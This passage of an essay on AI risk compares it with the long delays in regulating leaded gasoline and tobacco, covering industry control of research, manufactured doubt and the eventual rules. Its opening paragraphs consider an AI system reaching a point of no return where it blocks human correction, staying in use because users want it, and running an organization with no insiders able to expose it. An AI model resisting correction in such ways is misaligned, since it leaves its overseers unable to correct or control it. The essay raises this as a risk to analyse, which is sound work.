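This is partly right, but wanting a product is not the same as accepting its harm, especially when the harm falls on someone else. A driver who wants to get to work hasn't consented on behalf of a farmer whose land will flood, and how informed even the driver's own choice was depends partly on what oil companies knew and told the public. Tobacco also creates part of the demand for itself. Miller describes nicotine as hijacking the brain's reward system, after which many smokers arrange their days around the next dose. Still, trickery alone cannot explain why people kept burning oil long after they had heard about climate change,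 or why many of them dislike paying more for fuel. "Outwitted" therefore seems too strong for fossil fuels, at least as a full explanation.

The objection offers little reassurance about AI, because people may want a harmful AI system too. Miller recounts that when OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, users who had come to love it protested until the company kept it available. If popularity protected the oil industry for decades, it could also protect an AI system, even if the system outwitted no one.

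Defenders of the reassuring reading can also argue that a late correction is still a correction, as when lead was removed from gasoline. Predictions of disaster also have a poor record. Shariatmadari mentions Malthus on population and Yudkowsky's former claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, although he adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Those who find the record alarming can reply that people die before a late correction succeeds, as they did with Purdue, and that a late correction works only if people can still impose it. Russell fears it may take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl to alert people to the importance of controlling AI. Such a disaster would be a terrible way to learn, but people would at least still be alive and in charge afterwards.

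The alarming conclusion therefore depends on a point of no return, after which an AI system could block any attempt to correct it. Lead and CFC makers delayed the rules but never reached a point where they could prevent them permanently. Anyone who believes that AI could reach that point must rely on a forecast, much as Grace's critics do when they argue that future systems could overpower everyone.

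## Leaded gasoline and the causes of a fifty-year delay

The makers of lead additives held off national limits in the United States for about fifty years before they lost. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, asks why it took two years to put lead into gasoline and some sixty to get it out. One answer is ignorance of the danger to the public. Doctors knew how lead poisoned painters and smelter workers, but nobody had studied what small doses did to a whole population over decades, and officials were reluctant to ban a useful product on suspicion. The other answer is that the companies selling the additive controlled the evidence. They paid for most of the research on it and could block publication, so they caused much of the ignorance. More research should fix simple ignorance, but it may not help if the industry under suspicion is paying for it.

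### A penny's worth of lead

On December 9, 1921, General Motors researchers in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, would stop a gallon of gasoline from knocking. An engine knocks when part of its fuel ignites at the wrong moment, which wastes power and limits how far the engine can compress the fuel. Thomas Midgley, who ran the project, already knew of other remedies. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) shows from company papers that he and his superior, Charles Kettering, had studied ethanol, or ordinary alcohol, since 1916. Ethanol worked as well as lead when it made up 10 to 20% of the fuel, and Midgley told fellow engineers in 1922 that other countries used alcohol extensively.

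Treating a gallon of gasoline with lead cost only about a penny. Midgley calculated in 1923 that the additive could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and earn $36 million a year. Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024), a newsletter essay on AI risk, argues that General Motors suppressed ethanol, a harmless solution, because the company could not patent it and so could not make money from it.

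That is probably too simple. In 1925 the Ford Motor Company relayed a report that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make. At those prices, the alcohol in a gallon of 10% blend cost one or two cents, not much more than the lead, and it also replaced a tenth of a gallon of gasoline. But Ford competed with General Motors, and supplying a tenth of the country's motor fuel would have required a far larger alcohol industry. Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, said there was not enough grain. Kovarik has stronger evidence for a narrower point, that Midgley told the American Chemical Society in April 1925 that lead was the only material available, while his company's own files discussed several others.

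The government heard about the danger before the first sale. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the director of the division responsible objected that they might take a year and recommended relying on industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked DuPont, a partner in the venture, about the risk, Midgley replied that nobody had any experimental data, but that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, reconstruct this exchange from letters in the National Archives. The officials lacked evidence at this stage. They might have learned more from a year of experiments, but leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923 without that work.

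General Motors then paid for a study at the federal Bureau of Mines. The agreement kept progress reports from the press. By June 1924 the company had also obtained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication, and its new joint venture, the Ethyl Corporation, soon obtained the right to approve them. Bureau officials left the word "lead" out of internal letters in case a newspaper saw them.

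### Deaths, a conference and 252 men

In late October 1924, workers who made the lead additive at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and convulse. Of 49 workers, five died and 35 fell severely ill. (Kovarik in one place counts seven deaths.) New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded gasoline. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines released its preliminary findings, which called the danger of lead accumulating in streets "seemingly remote". Critics, including Alice Hamilton, one of the country's foremost authorities on lead, noted that the bureau had kept its test animals' cages well ventilated, so lead dust could not build up in them.

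In a speech on April 21, 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so insidiously that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed (quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). Of the early warnings, his best fits what happened later. Clark's letter was earlier but private, so 1925 is the fairest date for the warning about harm to the general public.

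A month later the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought companies, unions and doctors together in Washington. He told them no federal law allowed his service to control the shipment of such substances, even if they proved harmful. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Henderson and Hamilton opposed it, but Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said city health statistics gave no grounds for a ban. Most public health officials agreed that a ban needed proof.

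Their caution may well have been sincere, but some of the experts were less independent than they looked. Emery Hayhurst, a respected Ohio health official, publicly vouched for leaded gasoline while consulting for Ethyl. He also secretly passed a workers' health group's unpublished criticisms to the government. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who had studied the additive for Ethyl, wrote to a federal official that he was convinced there was "some hazard" and asked him to keep the remark confidential.

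Ethyl suspended sales, and Cumming appointed a committee of medical scientists. They tested 252 men in and around Dayton and Cincinnati: 77 drivers who had used leaded fuel over two years, 57 garage and filling-station workers who handled it, 57 drivers and garage workers who used only unleaded fuel, and 61 workers from two plants with heavy lead dust. The committee saw some damage to red blood cells but no obvious lead poisoning. After seven months it found "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that suitable regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use.

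This design could hardly have detected the harm that Henderson predicted. The subjects were all working men, not children, and two years is a short time for a poison that accumulates. Committee member Reid Hunt estimated that street air would contain about 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, relying on a test at Ethyl's laboratory which implied that most of the lead stayed in the engine. By the 1960s, the air in American cities contained more than 1 microgram per cubic metre. Much of that fiftyfold difference may reflect forty years of extra traffic, but for most of those years no independent scientist was checking.

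The committee members knew their study was limited. They warned that wider use and longer experience might reveal chronic disease, and they urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the research. The government never did this further research.

### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe was a young Cincinnati physician whom General Motors had hired in 1924 to investigate hazards in the lead plants. At the conference he promised that if anyone showed an actual hazard, the companies would stop distributing leaded gasoline at once. Until then, he said, they could not discard such a useful material on the basis of opinion. The historian Alan Loeb later named this the Kehoe Rule. It placed the burden of proof on people who suspected harm, and sales continued while they looked for evidence.

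Kehoe's demand for facts was partly reasonable, because nobody can prove that a substance is harmless in every respect, a point the lead industry was still making in 1975. A hospital director at the conference proposed the opposite rule, keeping the fuel off the market until somebody showed conclusively that it was not poisonous. Taken literally, that would be almost impossible to satisfy. But *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) explains, following Loeb, that Kehoe's rule suited Ethyl whether or not exhaust was harmful. If it was harmful, the company could still keep selling until the proof arrived, while the public bore the damage. The rule also didn't require any independent person to look for harm.

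In practice, Kehoe did the research. The Public Health Service accepted his advice that industry should pay for any further studies. The lead industry built his laboratory, financed most of his research and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the University of Cincinnati. He was also Ethyl's medical director. In 1966 he told a Senate committee that his laboratory had done most of the work on lead in the general population, with money from the makers and distributors of lead additives.

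Outside researchers who found evidence of harm were not always able to continue their work. In 1943 Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had been poisoned by lead. Kovarik recounts that lead industry officials offered Byers research money, then threatened to sue him when he refused it, and that his research did not continue. This pressure was cruder than the tobacco industry's later organized campaigns to manufacture doubt, but it also kept evidence from accumulating.

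Kehoe held that people naturally absorb lead, that the body can cope with it, that it is harmless below a threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold. He put the threshold for adults at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. He could easily find lead in people with no special exposure, but they had also grown up around industrial lead, so its presence did not show that it was natural. He had no measurement of uncontaminated lead levels, so he was comparing exposed people with one another.

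### What ended the delay

The geochemist Clair Patterson was trying to determine the age of the earth from lead in meteorites when he found that lead from the air, clothing and even his own hair contaminated his samples. In a 1965 paper he estimated that air naturally contained about 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, roughly a two-thousandth of the level in American cities. He calculated that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors and concluded, according to Caltech, that they were suffering "severe chronic lead insult". Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson lost research funding and almost lost his job, but he found other support, and later work confirmed his findings.

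Patterson had shown that typical lead levels were not natural. He had not measured their effect on children, so a sceptic could accept his figures and still deny the harm. His paper reopened the question, but officials did not base the eventual rule on it. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, say the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) thought Patterson was probably right but could not easily connect his results to a specific amount of lead in gasoline. It also feared that a successful attack on a single scientist could get the regulation overturned in court. It relied instead on a wider set of studies, including evidence about lead in dirt and dust near roads.

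Bridbord and Hanson drafted that regulation as young employees of the new agency. They note that before 1970 no federal agency had a clear mandate to protect the public from environmental hazards. The 1970 Clean Air Act gave the EPA power over fuel additives that would endanger public health. It also required 90% cuts in three other kinds of exhaust pollution. Carmakers planned to make these cuts with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust by passing it over platinum, and lead ruins the platinum. The court opinion in *Amoco v. EPA*, on Justia, describes the resulting fuel rule, which took effect on July 1, 1974 and was meant to secure unleaded gasoline for the new cars.

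General Motors, which had introduced leaded gasoline, had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer had a stake in the additive. It also had a strong commercial reason to want lead out of gasoline.

The health rule was harder to win. In 1972 the EPA also proposed limits on lead in gasoline for older cars, then spent nearly two years revising them. A lobbyist for an additive maker offered Hanson a much better-paid job. Several members and contributors of the panel that wrote a scientific report for the EPA had links to the oil and lead industries. Opposition also came from outside industry. Elliot Richardson, the secretary of health, wrote that there was no firm evidence of harm to the general public, and scientists who treated children poisoned by old paint feared that gasoline would draw money and attention away from those children. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental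 group, obtained a court order that forced a decision, and the EPA issued the rule in December 1973. The average gallon then contained 2.2 grams of lead. The rule would have cut the average across each refinery's gasoline to 0.5 grams per gallon by 1979.

Ethyl and other companies sued, and in January 1975 a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule. All nine judges of the court then reheard the case, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, and upheld the rule by five votes to four in March 1976. The central question was how much proof the words "will endanger" required. The majority held that the agency could assess a risk and act on a significant one before the harm occurred. The decision rejected Kehoe's rule, but it did not require companies to prove that lead was safe. The Environmental Law Reporter took the close vote and deep disagreement as a sign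 that courts still had difficulty reviewing decisions about future harm.

### Proof that came after the rule

Needleman and colleagues provided some of the best evidence of harm in a 1979 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Blood tests show mainly recent exposure, so the researchers collected milk teeth, which store lead for years, from more than 2,000 schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. They then compared 58 children with high tooth lead to 100 with low tooth lead. The high-lead children scored about 4 points lower on an IQ test after the researchers adjusted for family background. Teachers, who did not know the lead results, also reported more distractible and disorganized behaviour as lead rose.

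The result was important because none of these children had obvious lead poisoning. According to PBS's *The Man Who Warned the World About Lead*, researchers before Needleman had thought lead poisoning was a short-term problem that doctors could easily treat. However, the comparison could not rule out every other difference between the families, and measuring lead in teeth does not show whether it came from gasoline or paint. A scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and a law firm that represented Ethyl prompted a further inquiry in 1991, but both attacks failed.

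Evidence about the source of the lead came from NHANES II, a federal health survey that took blood from nearly 10,000 people between 1976 and 1980. Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that average blood lead had fallen by 37%, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, while the use of lead in gasoline fell by about half. The two fell together, in adults as well as children. Peeling paint could hardly explain a fall in almost every group at once, though less lead in food probably contributed. If lead in the air had been a negligible source, as the industry claimed, cutting it should have made little difference to blood lead.

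The EPA used this new evidence in 1985 to justify a much deeper cut. It lowered the limit for each gallon of leaded gasoline from 1.1 grams to 0.5 in July 1985 and to 0.1 at the start of 1986. Its economists, led by Joel Schwartz, had compared the costs and benefits for 1986:

| Item | Estimate for 1986, in millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Extra cost of refining | 608 |
| Lower vehicle maintenance costs | 914 |
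| Better health and learning among children | 600 |
| Lower blood pressure among adults | 5,897 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |

The blood-pressure figure is by far the largest and rests on the newest and least certain evidence. But the benefits of the cut exceeded its cost even without that figure, because the savings on maintenance alone were greater than the refining cost. Lead corroded exhaust systems and fouled spark plugs, so by the 1980s drivers as a group were losing money on the additive.

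The correction had side effects. Refiners needed another way to prevent knocking, and many chose a compound called MTBE. McGarity (2019), in *MTBE*, describes how the compound reduced smog but had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks by the end of the 1990s, polluting groundwater across the country. He blames regulators for missing five chances to prevent or limit the pollution.

### Which years each explanation covers

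The lag from the warning date to the rule date was 49 years if the unleaded-fuel rule of 1974 counts as the first rule to cut the harm materially, or 51 years if the rule date is 1976, when the courts cleared the health rule. The use of leaded gasoline on American roads had almost ended by 1986, 61 years after Henderson's speech, but the federal ban on the last leaded fuel for road vehicles did not take effect until 1996.

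There was no delay if we count from the evidence date. Richardson's department still doubted the harm in the early 1970s. A committee of its own scientists recommended phasing lead out a few years later, and Needleman's study of children's teeth and the national survey came after that. Most independent experts probably accepted the harm only in the late 1970s, so the rule came slightly before the evidence date. Whether regulators deserve praise for acting this early depends on why the evidence took so long to appear.

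| Period | Length | In favour of ignorance | In favour of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sale to committee report, 1923–1926 | 3 years | Doctors had no good account of slow poisoning by small doses | Companies sold first and could veto the main study |
| Committee report to Patterson, 1926–1965 | 39 years | Everyone was exposed, so clean comparisons were hard | Industry paid for most of the research |
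| Patterson to the health rule, 1965–1973 | 8 years | Health officials had real doubts about gasoline | Industry-funded studies dominated the literature |
| Health rule to final judgment, 1973–1976 | 3 years | Judges disagreed about how much proof the law required | Additive makers sued |
| Final judgment to the 0.1-gram limit, 1976–1986 | 10 years | The best evidence on children was still arriving | Industry attacked that evidence |

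Control explains much more of the 39 years than ignorance does. The 1926 committee had said what remained unknown and how to investigate it. Researchers could have measured lead in street air and followed exposed people for longer without waiting for Patterson's laboratory. Unexposed people were hard to find, but they became harder to find the longer companies sold leaded gasoline, which made its harm harder to prove. Bridbord and Hanson note that before the phase-down, virtually every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, so scientists could not have identified harm below that level.

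The companies did not cause the delay alone. The Public Health Service chose to let industry pay, and Congress did not fund an alternative. *The Polluters* (Howard, 2011), a review of a history of chemical pollution, describes highly intelligent, often well-meaning experts who thought they knew best how to manage it. That description may fit some of the officials of 1926 better than corruption or ignorance does. The lack of a federal law also contributed, though perhaps less than it seems, because cities and states had already shown that they could ban leaded gasoline. New York City kept its ban for more than three years, well past the committee's report, though other places dropped theirs sooner.

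The 1970s support a reassuring reading of the corporate record, because a new agency, an outside lawsuit and a precautionary law overcame a rich industry before the science was complete, and exposure then fell within a few years. The four decades before that are mostly grounds for alarm, and the timing of the eventual success arguably owed a lot to luck. Catalytic converters gave carmakers a reason to oppose lead that was unrelated to lead poisoning in children. Bridbord and Hanson write that the removal of lead "almost did not happen". They were praising their own colleagues and may have exaggerated, but the court case was decided by one vote.

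### The cost

In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022), McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated how many IQ points Americans alive in 2015 had lost to childhood lead exposure. They used national surveys of children's blood lead from 1976 onward. For earlier decades, which had no such surveys, they inferred blood lead from leaded gasoline consumption. They then applied published estimates of the IQ lost at each blood lead level. More than 170 million people, about half the population, had blood lead above 5 micrograms per decilitre as young children. The estimated loss totalled 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person, and averaged 5.9 among people born from 1966 to 1970.

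These totals are less exact than they look. Much of the sample grew up before the surveys began, so their exposure is estimated from a model, and any error in the assumed link between lead and IQ is multiplied across the whole population. The blood surveys also capture lead from paint, pipes and food, so gasoline did not cause the entire loss. But the totals leave out people who died before 2015, people in other countries, and all harm other than lost IQ. Type Investigations (2000) cites a 1985 EPA study which estimated that up to 5,000 Americans died each year from lead-related heart disease before the phase-out.

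In 2026, University of Utah researchers looked more directly at the decades before the surveys by measuring lead in hair from Utah residents. Some of the hair was about a century old and had been kept in family scrapbooks. Lead levels had fallen roughly a hundredfold since the years before 1970. The sample was small and local, and because nearby smelters closed during the same period, the fall can't be credited only to the removal of lead from gasoline.

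### Sales abroad and in the air

The American phase-out of leaded gasoline did not end production of the additive for other markets. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that virtually every country was adding lead to its motor fuel at the peak in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1996 the World Bank recommended a global phase-out, which it estimated would save more than ten times its cost in health care. Many poorer countries kept using leaded fuel well after that, and the companies that still made the additive had a strong incentive to keep selling to them.

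One of those companies, Innospec, broke the law to do so. In 2010 it pleaded guilty in American and British cases over bribes to officials in Iraq and Indonesia, and agreed to pay about $40 million. It had paid kickbacks to win Iraqi contracts, and later paid Iraqi officials to make sure a rival, lead-free additive failed a test. In Indonesia its agents bribed officials to keep buying lead when the country was planning to give it up. American regulators had published their evidence of harm two decades earlier, so ignorance can explain very little of this part of the delay.

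Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for road vehicles, stopped in July 2021, according to the United Nations Environment Programme. That was 35 years after the American limit fell to 0.1 grams and 96 years after Henderson's speech.

Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel and are now the largest source of lead in American air. Many of them need high-octane gasoline, and regulators have to approve any substitute for each combination of engine and airframe. In October 2023 the EPA formally found that emissions from these aircraft endanger public health. The government must therefore regulate the emissions, but the finding does not itself ban the fuel. Federal regulators and the aviation industry aim to eliminate leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030. Until then, a 2024 law requires airports that sold it in 2022 to keep it available, unless they can offer an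 approved unleaded fuel that works in nearly all piston aircraft.

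## Tobacco and organized resistance to correction

For forty years the lead industry paid for most of the research on its own product, so little damaging evidence appeared. Cigarette makers had no such protection after 1950, when five research teams within nine months reported a link between smoking and lung cancer. The companies could not suppress those studies, but they could still influence how convincing they looked.

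The tobacco companies say they were waiting for the science to settle, as many doctors were. Their critics say the companies worked to stop it from ever seeming settled. Both accounts fit the early 1950s fairly well, because many people with no stake in tobacco also had doubts. The companies' actions in later decades are much harder to explain as waiting.

### The studies of 1950

Doctors had suspected for some time that tobacco caused lung cancer. *Epidemiological science and cancer control* notes that Isaac Adler named tobacco and alcohol as possible causes in 1912, in the first monograph on the disease. In 1939 a German researcher named Müller compared 86 men who had lung cancer with 86 healthy men of similar ages. Three of the patients were non-smokers, compared with 14 of the healthy men. But English-speaking scientists rarely cited the German work until much later, partly because of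 the war, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*.

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis probably explained part of the rise. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, both smokers, expected car exhaust and newly tarred roads to explain more of it than cigarettes.

Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, describe how they tested this at twenty London hospitals. Interviewers questioned 709 patients with lung cancer about their smoking. For each one they also questioned a patient of the same sex and similar age, usually in the same hospital, who had some other disease. A smoker was anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year. The results for men were:

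| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Men with lung cancer | 647 | 2 |
| Men with other diseases | 622 | 27 |

The groups look similar at first because nearly every man smoked. But there were about 324 smokers for every non-smoker among the men with cancer, and only 23 among the others:

(647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27) ≈ 14.

Because lung cancer is rare, this ratio is roughly how many times more likely a smoker was to get it than a nonsmoker. Thun's *When truth is unwelcome* gives the same figure and points out that nobody in 1950 had the methods to calculate and interpret it. The figure is imprecise because it depends heavily on two men. Among male smokers, 26% of those with lung cancer smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the others.

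Doll and Hill checked whether the interviewers had questioned cancer patients more closely by looking at 209 patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have lung cancer. If the interviewers' expectations had affected the answers, these patients should have looked like heavy smokers, but their recorded habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer. It was still unclear why inhaling seemed to make no difference, and the cause might have been arsenic from insecticides rather than tobacco itself.

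In the United States, Ernest Wynder began interviewing lung-cancer patients in 1948, while still a medical student. Evarts Graham, a distinguished surgeon and heavy smoker, initially doubted that the study was needed but agreed to help. According to Doll and Hill's summary of the Americans' results, only 1.3% of 605 men with lung cancer had averaged less than one cigarette a day over the previous twenty years, compared with 14.6% of other male hospital patients. About 51% of the cancer patients smoked more than twenty a day, compared with 19% of the others.

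Most doctors were unconvinced. Thun observes that most of them smoked and few were familiar with this kind of study, which starts with sick people and asks about their past. Researchers therefore began following healthy people over time. Doll and Hill enrolled some 40,000 British doctors, and by 1954 both their study and a large American one had found far more lung cancer among smokers.

Even this did not rule out one serious objection. Ronald Fisher, perhaps the leading statistician of the day and also a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, suggested that a gene might both incline people to smoke and give them cancer. In 1959 the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues used simple arithmetic to show that if smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, and smoking is not the cause, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of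 non-smokers carried it, at least 90% of smokers would have to, and nobody had found a gene that came close to fitting that pattern.

The American evidence date is probably 1957. A study group the Public Health Service had helped form concluded that excessive cigarette smoking causes lung cancer, and Surgeon General Leroy Burney told a congressional hearing much the same. *Tobacco and the invention of quitting* points out how often such statements included the word "excessive", which presumably let many smokers assume the warning was meant for others.

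### The Plaza Hotel and the "Frank Statement"

In 1953 Wynder, Graham and a colleague reported that painting cigarette tar on the skin of mice for more than a year had given about half of them tumours. The news alarmed smokers and investors, and that December the heads of the leading cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* credits their strategy to the public-relations adviser John W. Hill, who persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it.

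On January 4, 1954, the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million people. They said in it that medical research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities disagreed about the cause, and that nobody had proved that cigarettes were one. The companies called their customers' health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to cooperate with public health officials and announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee to fund research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity".

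When the American government sued the companies decades later, the companies argued that these pledges were not false when made and that they had kept them. The first claim has some merit, since an honest person could still think the case unproven in January 1954. The second is very weak. In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American companies and laboratories and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. The industry went on telling the public for decades that the question was open.

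The sugar industry used some of these methods before cigarette makers did. It set up its own research foundation in 1943, and *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954.

### How manufactured doubt works

*Manufactured doubt* is a paid effort to make settled evidence look unsettled to delay rules or liability. It exploits the usual reluctance of officials and juries to act before experts agree. An industry that wants to stop them therefore only needs to keep the disagreement going, and doesn't have to prove its product safe.

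One method is to fund research that draws attention away from the product. The tobacco committee paid scientists to do real research, much of it on the general biology of cancer rather than on cigarettes. Each project could be sound, but together they drew attention to heredity and other possible causes, and gave universities a reason to stay on good terms with the industry. *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (Brandt, 2012) argues that the whole campaign depended on creating such conflicts of interest. Some funded research served the industry more directly. Tobacco in Australia's *The mechanisms of influence* cites a 2017 review of tobacco papers in one toxicology journal. Of the papers with industry-affiliated authors, 76% reached conclusions that favoured the industry, and none reached an unfavourable one.

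The industry could also demand more proof. No single study excludes every alternative explanation, so a company can repeat the demand after each new result. Robert Kehoe had asked for proof that lead was harmful when hardly anyone had looked for it, but cigarette makers kept asking after the proof had arrived. According to the European Environment Agency, they began making the same demand about secondhand smoke in the 1970s. When the Environmental Protection Agency tried to assess that risk, Philip Morris responded with political and procedural obstacles that it called "sand in the gears". Landman and Glantz (2009) estimate that this delayed the assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992.

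Doubt is more persuasive when it comes from someone who seems independent, so companies recruited experts. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes how the academic J. J. Boddewyn was named as the author of trade-association reports in 1983 and 1986 that did not disclose his links to the industry. He also agreed to testify to a New Zealand parliamentary committee for $10,000 and his travel expenses. In 1989 Boddewyn admitted in a journal that his paid work for the industry made him biased, but the reports had already circulated for years. Ordinary citizens could also lend credibility. *The Creation of Industry Front Groups* (Apollonio and Bero, 2007) shows that R. J. Reynolds created a coalition called Get Government Off Our Back in 1994 to fight federal tobacco regulation. Because the company hid its role, the group won support from the public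 and legislators.

All this would have failed quickly if the companies had published what they knew, so they kept damaging findings internal. Lawyers often helped by supervising research, and could claim that documents about it were confidential legal advice. According to Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), a federal judge eventually found that the companies controlled nicotine levels to make sure smokers became and stayed addicted, while publicly denying that they did so.

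Finally, companies changed their products and markets as rules arrived. They promoted filters in the 1950s and later "light" and low-tar brands. Smokers thought these brands were safer but tended to smoke them more intensely. When governments considered binding rules, companies offered voluntary agreements instead. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document for a British tobacco company as evidence that firms knew these agreements were ineffective and used them to prevent effective laws. The industry also ran programmes against youth smoking, which either had no effect on it or increased it. As sales fell in rich countries, companies looked for customers in poorer ones.

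Wendell Potter, a former communications executive at a health insurer, describes tobacco as two industries, one selling cigarettes and the other selling doubt. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* quotes him and calls tobacco's methods a playbook that others later adopted, including some oil companies in disputes over climate policy.

Most of these methods required money and patience. When Graham read the final draft of the 1950 paper, he reportedly warned Wynder that smokers would dislike the message, that tobacco interests would oppose it vigorously, and that the press and government would be reluctant to support it. The industry's strategy worked for decades even against people who had expected something like it from the start, which suggests that the industry did not need to be cleverer than its critics.

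### What weakened the strategy

The tobacco industry's first major setback was the Surgeon General's report of January 11, 1964. Surgeon General Luther Terry had let the tobacco companies veto any proposed member of his advisory committee, and about half of the members smoked, so nobody could plausibly accuse them of starting out biased against tobacco. The committee reviewed more than 7,000 scientific articles and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

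The political response was much weaker than the report. Congress required a mild caution on cigarette packs from 1966 but stopped states and federal regulators from demanding a stronger one. Companies later cited the label in court as evidence that smokers knew the risk. In 1971 cigarette advertisements disappeared from American radio and television, but broadcasters also dropped many of the free anti-smoking messages they had run to balance them.

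For about forty years the companies also paid no damages to smokers who sued. They told the public that nobody had proved smoking was harmful, and told juries that the plaintiffs had known it was harmful and smoked anyway. These claims undermined each other, but jurors rarely learned what the companies privately believed.

Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm representing the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's documents. In April 1994 the heads of the seven largest American tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A month later, Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco, received some 4,000 pages from a sender who called himself "Mr. Butts". They included a 1963 memo in which Brown & Williamson's own lawyer wrote that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive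 drug".

Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's former head of research, could explain what such papers meant. He testified in a Mississippi lawsuit in 1995 and said on television the following year that the company knew nicotine was addictive and manipulated its effect. CBS had at first held back the interview for fear of a lawsuit. Brown & Williamson sued Wigand and gave journalists a 500-page dossier attacking his character. Insiders suffered considerably for exposing the industry, and an organization run by AI might have nobody in a position to expose it.

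The state lawsuits also removed the industry's best courtroom argument, that smokers were to blame for smoking. Mississippi sued in 1994, and most other states followed, to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. A jury could hardly blame a state's taxpayers for those smokers' choices. In November 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with 46 states, agreeing to limit some of their marketing and to pay at least $206 billion over 25 years. The settlement also dissolved the research committee, by then renamed, and two similar bodies, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts.

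The companies covered much of the settlement's cost by raising prices, at first by about 45 cents a pack, so it worked rather like a tax on smokers. The higher prices probably led some smokers to quit, but the settlement also gave states a financial interest in continued sales, because the payments depended partly on how many cigarettes the companies sold.

The federal government brought its own case under a law designed to fight organized crime. In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) that the manufacturers had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public. This was the clearest official finding against the claim that they had merely been slow. The penalties were weak by comparison. An appeals court had already ruled out the government's demand for $280 billion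 of past profits, and Kessler concluded that she lacked authority even to order a programme to help smokers quit, as CSP Daily News' *Cigarette makers lose lawsuit* reported. She banned words such as "light" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. FindLaw's *A judge accepts a claim paralleling the mafia and the tobacco industry* called the shaming ingenious but noted that investors were unimpressed. After years of appeals over the wording, the corrections began to appear in November 2017.

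The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty came into force in 2005. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's commercial interests, an unusual rule that addresses the industry's strategy of the previous fifty years. The treaty had 176 parties by July 2012, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*, and a few more have joined since. The United States signed the treaty but has never ratified it.

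### How much smoking remains

About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and roughly 10% do now. In Britain, 80% of men smoked in 1950 and fewer than 30% did by 2005, according to *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005). These are large declines for an addictive habit, but the World Health Organization estimated that about 1.2 billion people still used tobacco in 2024, not many fewer than in 2000. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) puts tobacco deaths at over 8 million a year, while the organization's more recent figure is over 7 million.

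If 1939 is the warning date and the 1971 broadcast ban was the first American rule to cut the harm materially, the lag was 32 years, or 14 years from the evidence date of 1957. Both figures are low estimates, because higher taxes and smoke-free workplaces, most of which came later, probably did more than the broadcast ban. The end date has not arrived, 69 years after the evidence date.

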